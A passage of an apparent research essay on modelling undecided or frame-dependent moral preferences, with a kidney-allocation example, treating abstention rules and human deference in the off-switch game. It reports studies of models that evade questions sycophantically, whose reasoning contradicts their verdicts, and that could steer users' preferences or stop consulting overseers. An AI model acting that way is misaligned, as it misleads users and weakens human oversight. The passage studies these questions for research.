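The rules fall into three families, based on the difference between the patients, how deserving both are, and conflict between features. In the models of people who have to choose, someone who would have flipped a coin either draws again until the result is one of the patients or picks one at random.

In the main survey, 132 people judged 40 random pairs of patients with the coin available, and another 132 judged the same pairs without it. The researchers left out 26 people who never used the coin. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many people each rule fitted best.

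| The person declines when | Coin available (106 people) | Forced choice (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' scores differ by less than λ | 29 | 26 |
| The patients' scores differ by more than λ | 11 | 31 |
| Both scores are below λ | 8 | 1 |
| Both scores are above λ | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature by at least λ | 0 | 2 |
| Other models, mostly a neural network | 36 | 71 |

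No single rule fitted everyone. The neural network's success is misleading because it nearly memorised its training answers. When the coin was available, it typically predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing. The rule of declining to choose when both patients seem deserving was common with the coin and almost disappeared without it. McElfresh and colleagues can't tell whether people change their rule when they have to choose or whether the assumption about forced answers is wrong.

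The conflict rule's failure doesn't count against imprecise values, because Dora doesn't follow that rule. With λ at 0, the rule amounts to accepting every weight from 0 to 1, whereas her weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6. None of the rules describes a limited range, because all of them assume the person has one exact score for each patient.

The "small difference" rule also weakens the sweetening test. Suppose a relative of Emil's has a weight of exactly 0.5 but flips a coin whenever the scores differ by less than half a point. An extra half year for A makes the scores differ by only 0.25, so he stays undecided, just as Dora does.

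Later researchers have used the survey to train AI systems directly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, for example, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the survey answers, including the coin flips.

### Bradley-Terry and the difference between "equal" and "incomparable"

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a single score u and sets

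P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If Dora's answers divide evenly between the patients, the formula yields a difference of zero, as it would for an exact tie. Any improvement to A then gives A the higher score, and a system that always picks the higher score will give A the kidney. Such a system would therefore end up with Emil's values even though it was trained on Dora's answers.

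*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) traces the problem to the assumption of complete preferences, which rules out incommensurable options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also criticises alignment data, which developers generally collect by forced choice, a method that can make a fully rational person look irrational.

Simply adding a "no preference" answer to the Bradley-Terry model is not enough. In a version that Davidson published in 1970, that answer is most likely when the two scores are equal, so it still signals a tie. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead allow four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate score for each objective. With two objectives, let x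 be A's advantage on years gained and y A's advantage on years waited. Either can be negative. The answers then score as follows:

A is better: (x + y)/2

B is better: −(x + y)/2

Equal: α

Incomparable: γ|x − y|/√2 + β

As before, the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants α and β set how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and γ sets how strongly conflict between the objectives affects the answer. If the patients are identical, x and y are both zero and "equal" is the most likely answer. If A is much better on one objective and much worse on the other, x + y may be near zero, but |x − y| is large and "incomparable" becomes the most likely answer.

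We can apply this to the kidney case by counting each year as 5 units on either objective and setting α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.1√2, or about 0.14.

| Patients | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A would gain 8 years | 0% | 87% | 2% | 12% |
| A would gain 10 years | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| A would gain 10.5 years | 5% | 0% | 4% | 92% |
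| A would gain 12.5 years | 73% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The extra half year barely changes the answer, as the sweetening test predicts for Dora. With these settings, "incomparable" is the most likely answer when A would gain between 8 years 8 months and 12 years, the same range in which Dora prefers neither patient. The ranges match because, with two objectives and β = 0, the model's comparison between "better" and "incomparable" is equivalent to using a range of weights centred on 0.5 and extending γ/√2 to either side. Here the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, so the model behaves like Dora with noise added.

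Drago and colleagues developed the model mathematically and illustrated it in a simple simulated grid world, but did not test it on human answers. They also prove that under any model that meets their basic requirements, the fitting problem can have several local solutions, so standard methods may stop at one that is not the best. Their guarantee for such a solution includes an error term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data.

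With two objectives, they give a procedure for finding the best fit, and ideal data would determine the objectives, except for their order and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can explain the same answers. The model also treats "incomparable" as a sign of conflict between objectives. If a respondent gives that answer because she is confused or wants to avoid responsibility, the fitted model will include a conflict that she doesn't feel. The model also cannot represent Felix, whose weights depend on the question, because each patient's scores are fixed.

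### Storing the frame or leaving the case out

If Felix has no preference apart from the wording, the only accurate record is his verdict together with the question that produced it. A developer could train a model to reproduce such records, but the model would learn to change its verdict with the wording, so whoever writes the question could influence who gets the kidney. The developer could instead use the records to estimate the effect of each wording and remove it. That works for an effect that everyone shares, but if the constructive reading is right about Felix, removing the effect leaves nothing that could be called his verdict.

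Perhaps the developer should then leave the case out. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. For constructed preferences, they recommend better questions and cautious interpretation. They looked at 44 instances in which an annotator scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

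Ghafouri and colleagues classified unstable answers largely by content, calling an answer a non-attitude if the material gave no plausible basis for a preference. A choice between two kidney patients always gives some basis, so unstable answers about it would rarely count as non-attitudes. Their categories also have no obvious place for imprecise values. The closest is probably the constructed preference, but a better question wouldn't help Dora, who already understands the current one.

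Excluding inconsistent annotators instead of unstable cases can change the results substantially. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's classification of 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves models trained on the data.

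Removing unstable moral cases also removes the evidence that people were undecided about them. If a developer deletes every case in which A would gain between 8 years 8 months and 12 years, a standard model will still place its tipping point somewhere in that gap.

### What repeats and an undecided option cost

Boerstler and colleagues note that researchers usually survey each participant's moral preferences only once. A developer can find out what kind of instability a dataset contains without asking everyone about every case several times, which would multiply the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset.

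For example, a company with 10,000 judgments could pick 500 of them and ask the same people three more times, so that each person judges the case twice under each of two wordings. That adds 1,500 judgments, or 15 percent, and gives 1,000 pairs of answers to identical questions. If 30 percent of those pairs conflict, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points. The company could then estimate how much of the instability comes from wording, though four answers would be far too few to choose a label for any single case.

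Adaptive questioning, in which a program chooses each new case based on earlier answers, could reduce the number of questions needed, but it is least reliable for respondents whose answers are unstable. In simulations, Keswani and colleagues found that one such method still learned faster than random questioning when noise mainly affected close calls. When the simulated person's weights varied from answer to answer, as Dora's and Felix's do, adaptive questioning helped only if the variation was small. Another method they tested selects cases close to the model's current tipping point, where people's verdicts are also most likely to change.

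Adding an undecided option takes much less work than asking each question several times. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with a "Maybe" option was as useful as three ratings without it. Those ratings were used to choose which language model to trust as a rater of text, so the benefit may be different for moral verdicts. The main drawback is that undecided answers hide which way people lean. In McElfresh and colleagues' pilot, participants who had the option to flip a coin did so in almost 30 percent of their answers. Researchers can recover the lean by asking undecided participants which patient they would choose if they had to. They should ask this after offering the undecided option, because people who have just named a patient may be reluctant to admit that they could not decide.

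## When an AI system should withhold a verdict

A system trained on undecided answers can learn to give them, so its developer has to decide when it should. Abstaining on every case would make the system useless, and abstaining on the wrong cases would be little better. The right cases for abstaining depend on why people's verdicts change with the wording.

### The standard rule

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and silence costs c. If the probability that A should get the kidney is p, a verdict for A has an expected cost of 1 − p and a verdict for B has an expected cost of p. The system keeps its expected cost lowest if it follows this rule:

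Answer A if p > 1 − c

Answer B if p < c

Otherwise withhold

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the rule to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers only when it is more than 80 percent sure. If c is above 0.5, the system should always answer, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

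The rule works well only if the estimate of p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in that estimate, in either direction. They tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and found that the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

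A developer also has to decide which probability p stands for. If p is the share of Clara's answers that favour A (59 percent) and c is 0.2, the system would withhold a verdict no matter how many of her answers it had seen. On the error reading, p has to be the probability that her hidden weight favours A.

### Ten answers and a thousand

Suppose Clara states a weight each time a researcher asks, and the two wordings appear equally often, so their distortions cancel. Her answers have the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 0.10. An error is ten times as bad as withholding a verdict, so the system needs to be 90 percent sure before giving one.

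After ten answers, the average has a standard error of 0.032. If that average equals Clara's true weight of 0.53, a system with no prior view about the weight can be 83 percent sure that the weight exceeds 0.5. The system withholds a verdict in the 10-year case. After 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.003, and the system can be practically certain that Clara favours A.

Dora needs a different rule, because no single weight describes her. The system should give a verdict only if every weight she accepts favors the same patient. *Multi-label Chaining with Imprecise Probabilities* (2021) describes a similar rule for probabilities. If we know only that an outcome has a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, we cannot tell whether it is more likely than not, so we make no prediction.

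Suppose Dora states the lowest and highest weights she would accept, with the same noise, and her answers average 0.4 and 0.6. In the 10-year case, the system withholds a verdict after ten answers and after 1,000, because her range includes weights above 0.5, where A wins, and below 0.5, where A loses. The table shows how far each doubtful zone extends if the system must be 90 percent sure of Clara's weight, or of the relevant end of Dora's range.

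| Answers collected | Withholds about Clara if A would gain | Withholds about Dora if A would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 to 10.2 years | 8.2 to 13.1 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5 to 9.6 years | 8.6 to 12.1 years |
| Unlimited | Exactly the tying amount | 8.7 to 12.0 years |

More data shrink Clara's zone from 14 months to about six weeks. Dora's zone loses its blurred edges but is still more than three years wide. Researchers who work with sets of probabilities usually have Clara's kind of doubt in mind. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) describes sets that narrow to a single distribution as data accumulate, and leaves open whether a system should still abstain once it has all the information. The system should still abstain for Dora, because the width of her zone comes from her values, not the sample size.

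Confusing the two rules leads to mistakes that more data will not correct. In the 11-year case, Dora chooses A in 85 percent of her forced answers across the two wordings. With c at 0.2, a system that applied the standard rule to these frequencies would answer A. That answer predicts her next forced choice well, but she also accepts weights between 0.40 and 0.44, at which B is better.

The standard rule can also end Clara's doubtful zone too soon. If every question emphasizes waiting, the system would choose B after only ten answers, and after 1,000 it would give the wrong verdict with near certainty.

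Neither rule suits Felix, because he has no hidden weight to estimate and no fixed range to check. A thousand answers from him would mostly reflect how the questions were worded. A system can decline to attribute a preference to him and still reach a verdict on other grounds, such as a rule the hospital has published.

### What language models do when they may decline

When researchers offer a coin flip in the kidney case, people often choose it. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models the same option, but the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with an answer such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

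Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave undecided answers. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of those answers were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person was undecided.

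These figures are close to what chance would produce. If 30 percent of people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, and a model flips at random 30 percent of the time, then 70 percent of its flips will be for people who chose a patient, and it will miss 70 percent of the people who flipped. So the models seem to have learned roughly how often people are undecided, but little about when. Part of the failure was unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients and not the respondent.

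Newer models have similar trouble with questions that a person's preferences leave open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model lists of preferences and asked what followed from them. The models were much less accurate when nothing followed, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. In one task they compared two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. All four almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They usually did not mention that this was an assumption. A system that treated Dora this way would pick one consideration and base its verdict on that alone.

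Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped, but not reliably. When the task was to work out whether one item ranked above another, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more of the questions that could not be decided, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose this option for questions that had a definite answer.

Models decline very often when they are given different questions and different ways to decline. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48 and 100 percent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. "Depends" is an easy reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, which may explain the contrast with the coin. The neutral answers were still informative. Leaving them out made the ranking of values obtained from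 Llama 3.1 405B agree much better with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas, raising the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.7.

Training probably strongly influences how decisive a model is. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that older models such as Llama 2 often gave an action a middling probability, whereas newer ones such as GPT-5.1 were close to certain in most scenarios. The paper suggests that training on human preferences penalises non-committal replies. Claude Opus 4 was an exception in *MillStone* (2025), where it was the only model that frequently refused to take a stance on controversial issues when the prompt explicitly asked for one.

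### Measuring stability and decisiveness

A model that never declines may still give verdicts that depend on the wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but is instructed to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of severity and ran every combination 100 times. They recorded the verdict rate, or how often the model took a particular action, such as stopping the leak.

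Their stability measure is

S = 1 − √(average of V / 0.30)

where V is the variance of the five paraphrases' verdict rates at one level of severity, after subtracting what chance would produce. The largest variance that five rates can have is 0.30, so S runs from 0 to 1. Their decisiveness measure is

D = 1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p))

where p is the verdict rate at one level, averaged over the paraphrases. D is 1 if the model always does the same thing at a given level and 0 if it acts half the time. The table applies both formulas to four invented models that behave the same way at every level.

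| Verdict rates in the five paraphrases | Stability | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 percent | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 percent | 0 | 0.04 |

A model that always waits for a human belongs in the first row, so consistent abstention gets a perfect score on both measures. The last row shows a weakness in D. The model in that row makes the same choice on every run of a given paraphrase, yet it scores almost as badly on D as a model that acts at random. Because D uses an average over paraphrases, it mixes the effect of the frame with the variation between runs. Separating the two requires S and the rates for each paraphrase.

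None of the nine models met all of Libert and colleagues' conditions in every scenario. (The other two conditions are that verdicts should not go back and forth as the stakes rise, and that the model should choose an option that everyone involved prefers and permits.) Rewording alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict rate by 99 percentage points at one level of severity. The largest such change exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, and Libert and colleagues present the scores as a demonstration of the method.

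They consider two explanations, which resemble measurement error and the lack of an underlying preference in humans. The model may have an underlying policy that its answers express with error, or it may have no such policy. Their data are compatible with both. If the model has a policy, training it to ignore wording could make its answers match that policy more closely. If it has none, they argue, such training cannot be enough, and developers have to restrict the settings in which they use the model.

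### Consistent answers that are no better

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows how a model can become more consistent without judging better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical standpoint, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged best. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve its judgment.

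Reversing the order of the two options in 680 ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of them before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. In a second test, which used posts from people seeking advice about everyday conflicts, the model sided with the narrator no matter which party told the story in 45.3 percent of cases before training and 44.0 percent afterwards, essentially no change. After training, it accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2), and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

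The order of the options and the identity of the narrator can both act as frames, but training reduced only the influence of the order. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would therefore hide the narrator's remaining influence. They did not reward consistency directly, and they trained only one size of model, but the result recurred in two variants of the training, and prompting produced a similar pattern. With four worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict with the order in only 2.1 percent of the ambiguous dilemmas. It sided with the narrator less often, but still accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of posts. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without the examples.

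### What a model's instability is evidence of

The studies give little support to using a language model to identify cases that human values leave open, for example by rewording a dilemma 50 times and treating it as unsettled if the model's verdict changes. Dickerson and colleagues found that models were steady in cases where people were not. In forced choices between patients, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of answers from the models they tabulated. In Libert and colleagues' scenarios, models changed their verdicts drastically when the wording changed, but nobody has shown that people reading the same paraphrases would do so.

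A model's verdict can change with the wording because of a quirk of its training, even if everyone agrees about the case. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the verdict, and so a reason for the system to withhold it. We still need evidence from Dora to conclude that her values leave the case open. The system should explain to the user which of these reasons it has for withholding a verdict, since a better model might have an answer if the model is unreliable, but not if Dora's values leave the case open.

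Training for consistency can also hide a remainder without resolving it. Suppose a developer trains a system on Dora's forced answers and penalises it for giving different verdicts under the two wordings. In the 10-year case, the system could avoid the penalty by always answering A, always answering B or always withholding. If it settles on A, its reversals disappear, but Dora's values still permit B. Another training run might have settled on B instead. Someone who tested only the finished system would find a stable preference for A that Dora never had.

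The developer can guard against this by keeping each original answer with its frame, and by rewarding consistency only where people's own verdicts hold across wordings. Libert and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training reward because a model could probably raise them most easily by following rigid rules, and might then stop responding to features of a case that matter.

### Objections to silence

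The harm done by withholding a verdict depends on what happens next, but the standard rule treats it as fixed. Suppose that whenever the system withholds, the hospital gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longest, who is B. Withholding then has the same result as a verdict for B, so it is never better than both verdicts, however uncertain the system is. The system should name A whenever p exceeds 0.5.

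In Dora's case, such a default would determine who gets the kidney whenever the choice falls in the open range. B would get it unless A stood to gain more than 12 years, as if Dora gave years gained a weight of 0.4, the lowest she accepts. A system that withheld a verdict out of respect for her imprecise values would in effect replace them with a precise weight that nobody chose.

Language models often favour whatever will happen if nobody acts. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of scenarios in which inaction leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks; in the second, he will do it unless the driver stops him. Someone who answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets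 it die in the second. Across 218 pairs, eight models answered "no" both times in 6 to 55 percent of cases.

The average was 30 percent in these pairs, which Lee and colleagues selected because simulated advocates of five ethical theories disagreed about them. It was 12 percent in a sample of the pairs they left out. The models therefore seem to favour inaction most often in contested cases, where a developer would most want a system to abstain. The simulated advocates were also language models, so their disagreement does not show that people would disagree. When the models had to state a moral principle first, they chose inaction in both versions less often, but in part because they switched to acting in both.

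Withholding a verdict can also be a way to evade the question. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined replies that neither agreed nor disagreed with a user's unpopular opinion. Many addressed only the least contested part of the post. When a user accused political groups of hypocrisy, for instance, models replied that online discussions can become heated. GPT-5 also asked open-ended questions that moved the conversation elsewhere.

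One sign of evasion is that a system's willingness to answer depends on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), most assistants took a position on climate change with every user, but one did so in only 52 percent of its answers to one kind of climate sceptic and 58 percent of its answers to another. The climate evidence was the same for everyone, so uncertainty cannot explain the difference. Developers can test for this by varying the user and keeping the question fixed, much as they would test for framing effects.

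### Stating what pulls each way

A system that withholds a verdict can still report what the verdict depends on. In the 10-year case, it could tell the doctor that A would gain four more years of life than B, that B has waited four years longer, and that A comes first only if a year gained counts for more than a year waited. This gives the doctor everything the model of Dora's values contains, including why it yields no verdict. It also makes evasion harder, because the system has to address the actual conflict.

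Such a summary can mislead too. It has to mention one consideration first, and the order may influence the doctor, as it influenced the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. It can also make a one-sided case look balanced. If A would gain only 8 years, for example, B has the stronger claim at every weight Dora accepts, but a list of points for each patient would hide that. The system should therefore list the considerations and report whether they leave the case open.

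The considerations a system states may also have little influence on its verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) had people code a sample of model responses to moral dilemmas and found that the reasoning contradicted the stated decision in 13 percent of them. They also found that a language model used as a grader tended to record abstentions and hedged answers as verdicts. A developer who relies on such a grader will underestimate how often a system withholds a verdict.

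A dilemma sometimes leaves out a third option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to the two original options. Some goods, such as a kidney, cannot be divided, but in many disputes a system should look for a third option before it withholds a verdict.

### What published guidelines say

Companies' published guidelines tend to take this middle course. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced revised rules for the company's models, encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the defaults include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users or developers can override defaults of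 this kind but not the fixed rules.

In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic asks for judgment and nuance "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". The constitution itself, as rickmossart quotes it in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, adds that Claude can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". rickmossart objects that a system with so much influence needs firmer guidance.

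The objection has some force in the kidney case. A system with calibrated uncertainty about which weight is correct would follow the standard rule and should eventually answer. But uncertainty about metaethics includes the possibility that no weight is correct, in which case the system should keep withholding a verdict however much it learns. The quoted advice covers both possibilities but gives no way to choose between them. An instruction to present several perspectives also leaves open what the system should do when a doctor overrides that default and asks for one name. The system then faces a forced choice, and unless it also says that the case is open, the doctor can't tell its answer from a settled verdict.

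## When an AI system should hand the decision to people

If Dora's values leave the kidney case open and her doctor still wants one name, the system can defer to Dora by passing the decision back to her. Whether this improves the decision depends on what her answer adds. The standard model of deference assumes that it adds information about a preference she already has.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

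*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. Later researchers call this kind of problem an assistance game. The system can carry out a plan at once, propose it and wait, or do nothing. If it waits, the person can allow the plan or stop it.

Suppose the kidney will go to B, who is next on the list, unless the system assigns it to A. The system thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the doctor's values favour A, which would make the change worth +2. There is a 40 percent chance that they favour B, which would make it worth −2. Doing nothing is worth 0. The other possibilities are:

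Act at once: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

Ask a doctor who knows her values and stops the plan if it is bad: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Ask a doctor who approves or refuses by tossing a coin: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for an AI system, asking a person who always decides correctly is never worse than carrying out its plan or doing nothing, for the same reason that free information cannot hurt someone who uses it well. Asking is strictly better whenever the plan might turn out either good or bad. But if the person's approval is unrelated to the plan's value, asking is never better than the better of the other two options.

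Most people fall in between. If a doctor decides correctly with probability a, asking her is worth 1.2a − 0.8(1 − a), or 2a − 0.8. This exceeds 0.4 only if a is above 0.6, so she has to be right more often than the system would be without her. The paper's example of someone the system shouldn't ask is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who couldn't correct the car even if it were making a mistake.

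This is a problem for people like Dora, whose forced choices in the 10-year case favour A half the time across the two wordings. A system that assumes she has a hidden true value will conclude that her approval is no better than a coin toss. It will then value asking her at 0.2 and acting without her at 0.4, so it will stop asking, even though she never chose against her values.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

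Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon examine this problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their version of the game, a person first sends the system a set of her choices. The system estimates her utilities from them, then decides whether to carry out a new plan, keep the status quo or ask her. Their results for someone with complete preferences are as follows.

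| | System is certain of her utilities | System is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Asking ties with the better of acting and doing nothing | Asking is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Asking is never optimal | It depends on her errors and the system's uncertainty |

A system that faces an error-prone person will defer to them only if it tracks its own uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached the same conclusion. In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave systems 30 noisy choices to learn from. A system that reduced those choices to a single best estimate of the person's utilities never asked the person to decide.

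They then consider a rational person with two competing utilities, such as one for years gained and one for years waited. Forced to choose between options that she finds incomparable, she combines the two using a weight that varies at random from one choice to the next. Let d₁ and d₂ be A's advantages on the two considerations, t her average weight on the first, and τ the standard deviation of that weight. If τ is small,

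P(chooses A) ≈ Φ([t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose t is 0.5 and τ is 0.05. If A would gain 10.5 years, A's advantages are 4.5 and −4, and she chooses A 72 percent of the time. If A had instead waited as long as B and would gain half a year more, the average scores would differ by the same 0.25 points, but she would choose A practically every time. Her choices vary where the considerations conflict, and the system takes this variation for error. By the results above, a system that is certain of her utilities will then never ask her.

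As with other forced choices, random error around a fixed weight would produce the same percentages. The model also assumes that the weight varies around one stable average, so it has no term for wording. But if different wordings elicit different weights and nobody records the wording, the system's data would show much the same variation.

One proposed remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. The system then keeps a separate utility for each consideration, and one action dominates another only if it is better on every utility. No other action then dominates asking a person who makes no errors, even if the system is certain of that person's utilities.

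But "not dominated" is weaker than "best". We can represent Dora by the two ends of her range, where B is ahead at a weight of 0.4 and A at 0.6. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person keeps the status quo unless the new plan is better, so B gets the kidney if the system asks Dora, and A gets it if the system acts alone. Neither outcome dominates the other, so under the theorem the system may ask her but doesn't have to. They add that a system facing incomparable actions takes none of them, which again leaves the kidney with B.

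The proofs also assume that the system's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences and that she reports them honestly. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees fail if she and the system hold different beliefs about the facts. The proofs also require her utilities to exist before anyone asks about them, so they don't apply to Felix.

### What the person's answer adds

On the error reading, deferring to a doctor gives the system information, but one question may not give it enough. Clara, whose hidden weight favours A, names A 59 percent of the time if the system picks one of the two wordings at random. If doctors who favour B are equally error-prone, asking once is worth slightly less than acting without asking. If she states a weight ten times, with each wording used equally often, the average is on the correct side of 0.5 about 83 percent of the time, and asking is worth 0.86. Repeated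 questions with balanced wordings can therefore make it worthwhile to consult a doctor whom the system would otherwise have bypassed.

Dora's answer in the 10-year case gives the system no information about her values, because both verdicts are consistent with them. The system should still ask her, because somebody has to settle the matter and the doctor is answerable to the patients in a way that the software is not. The assistance game leaves this reason out, because in that model the only reason to ask a question is the information in the answer. The system should tell her that her values don't settle the case, so that she knows she has to make a decision rather than report one she has already made.

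Felix's answer may only reflect how the system words the question. If the system asks about years of life, he approves A, and if it asks about waiting, he approves B. He sincerely endorses the result each time. The system appears to be under human control, but whoever chose the wording had more influence on the outcome than Felix did.

### The power of whoever words the question

This influence can be large even if nobody acts against their own values. Suppose doctors like Dora decide 300 cases like the 10-year one under forced choice. They give about 200 kidneys to the patients who would gain more years when the form uses the "years" wording, but only about 100 when it uses the "waiting" wording. The choice of form redirects about 100 kidneys, yet no doctor has grounds to say her own decision was wrong.

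The doctors may not notice the form's influence either. In an experiment on sharing a common resource, *Defaults* (2024) found that 161 of 312 participants thought the suggested starting value had not affected them, although it significantly shifted the average amount people took. The shift in the average doesn't show that those 161 were mistaken, but it suggests that asking people whether a form influenced them is a poor safeguard.

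A system could learn to exploit people's sensitivity to wording without anyone intending it. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy they call "corporate", in which the system proposes whatever the person is most likely to accept rather than what would benefit her most. If the system also chooses how to word its proposals, this strategy would favor wording that wins approval.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the general problem of systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he comes to believe them and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him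 if the interaction lasts more than two steps. They call such a situation normatively ambiguous because no course of action is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob.

Training on human ratings can create a similar incentive. People usually rate a reply after reading it, so a system can raise its score by persuading them as well as by serving them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal, unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have.

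We can apply that test to wording by treating the weight from each form of the question as a separate set of preferences. Felix gave a weight of 0.42 when he chose and 0.57 when he matched. If A would gain 12 years, the system may give A the kidney, because A wins at both weights. If A would gain 10 years, A wins at only one, so the system must do nothing and B gets the kidney. The test prevents the system from steering Felix, but it also means that the default decides every case in which the two weights favor different patients.

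Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, offer a less rigid approach. Their policymaker doesn't know which frame reveals a person's true preferences, and treats the person under different frames much as economists treat different people in a society. If the policymaker dislikes this uncertainty, they favour policies that do reasonably well under every frame. This allows compromises that the stricter test may forbid. But the approach still assumes that some frame reveals what matters, and perhaps none does if the constructive reading is right about Felix.

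### Better questions and other ways to decide

The most direct remedy is to show the doctor both wordings and the verdict she gives under each, as in the last step of the crossed experiment. This would help Clara and Dora, but Felix might still keep whichever verdict he saw first. If the system randomises the order, neither patient has an advantage on average, but Felix's verdict still depends on the order.

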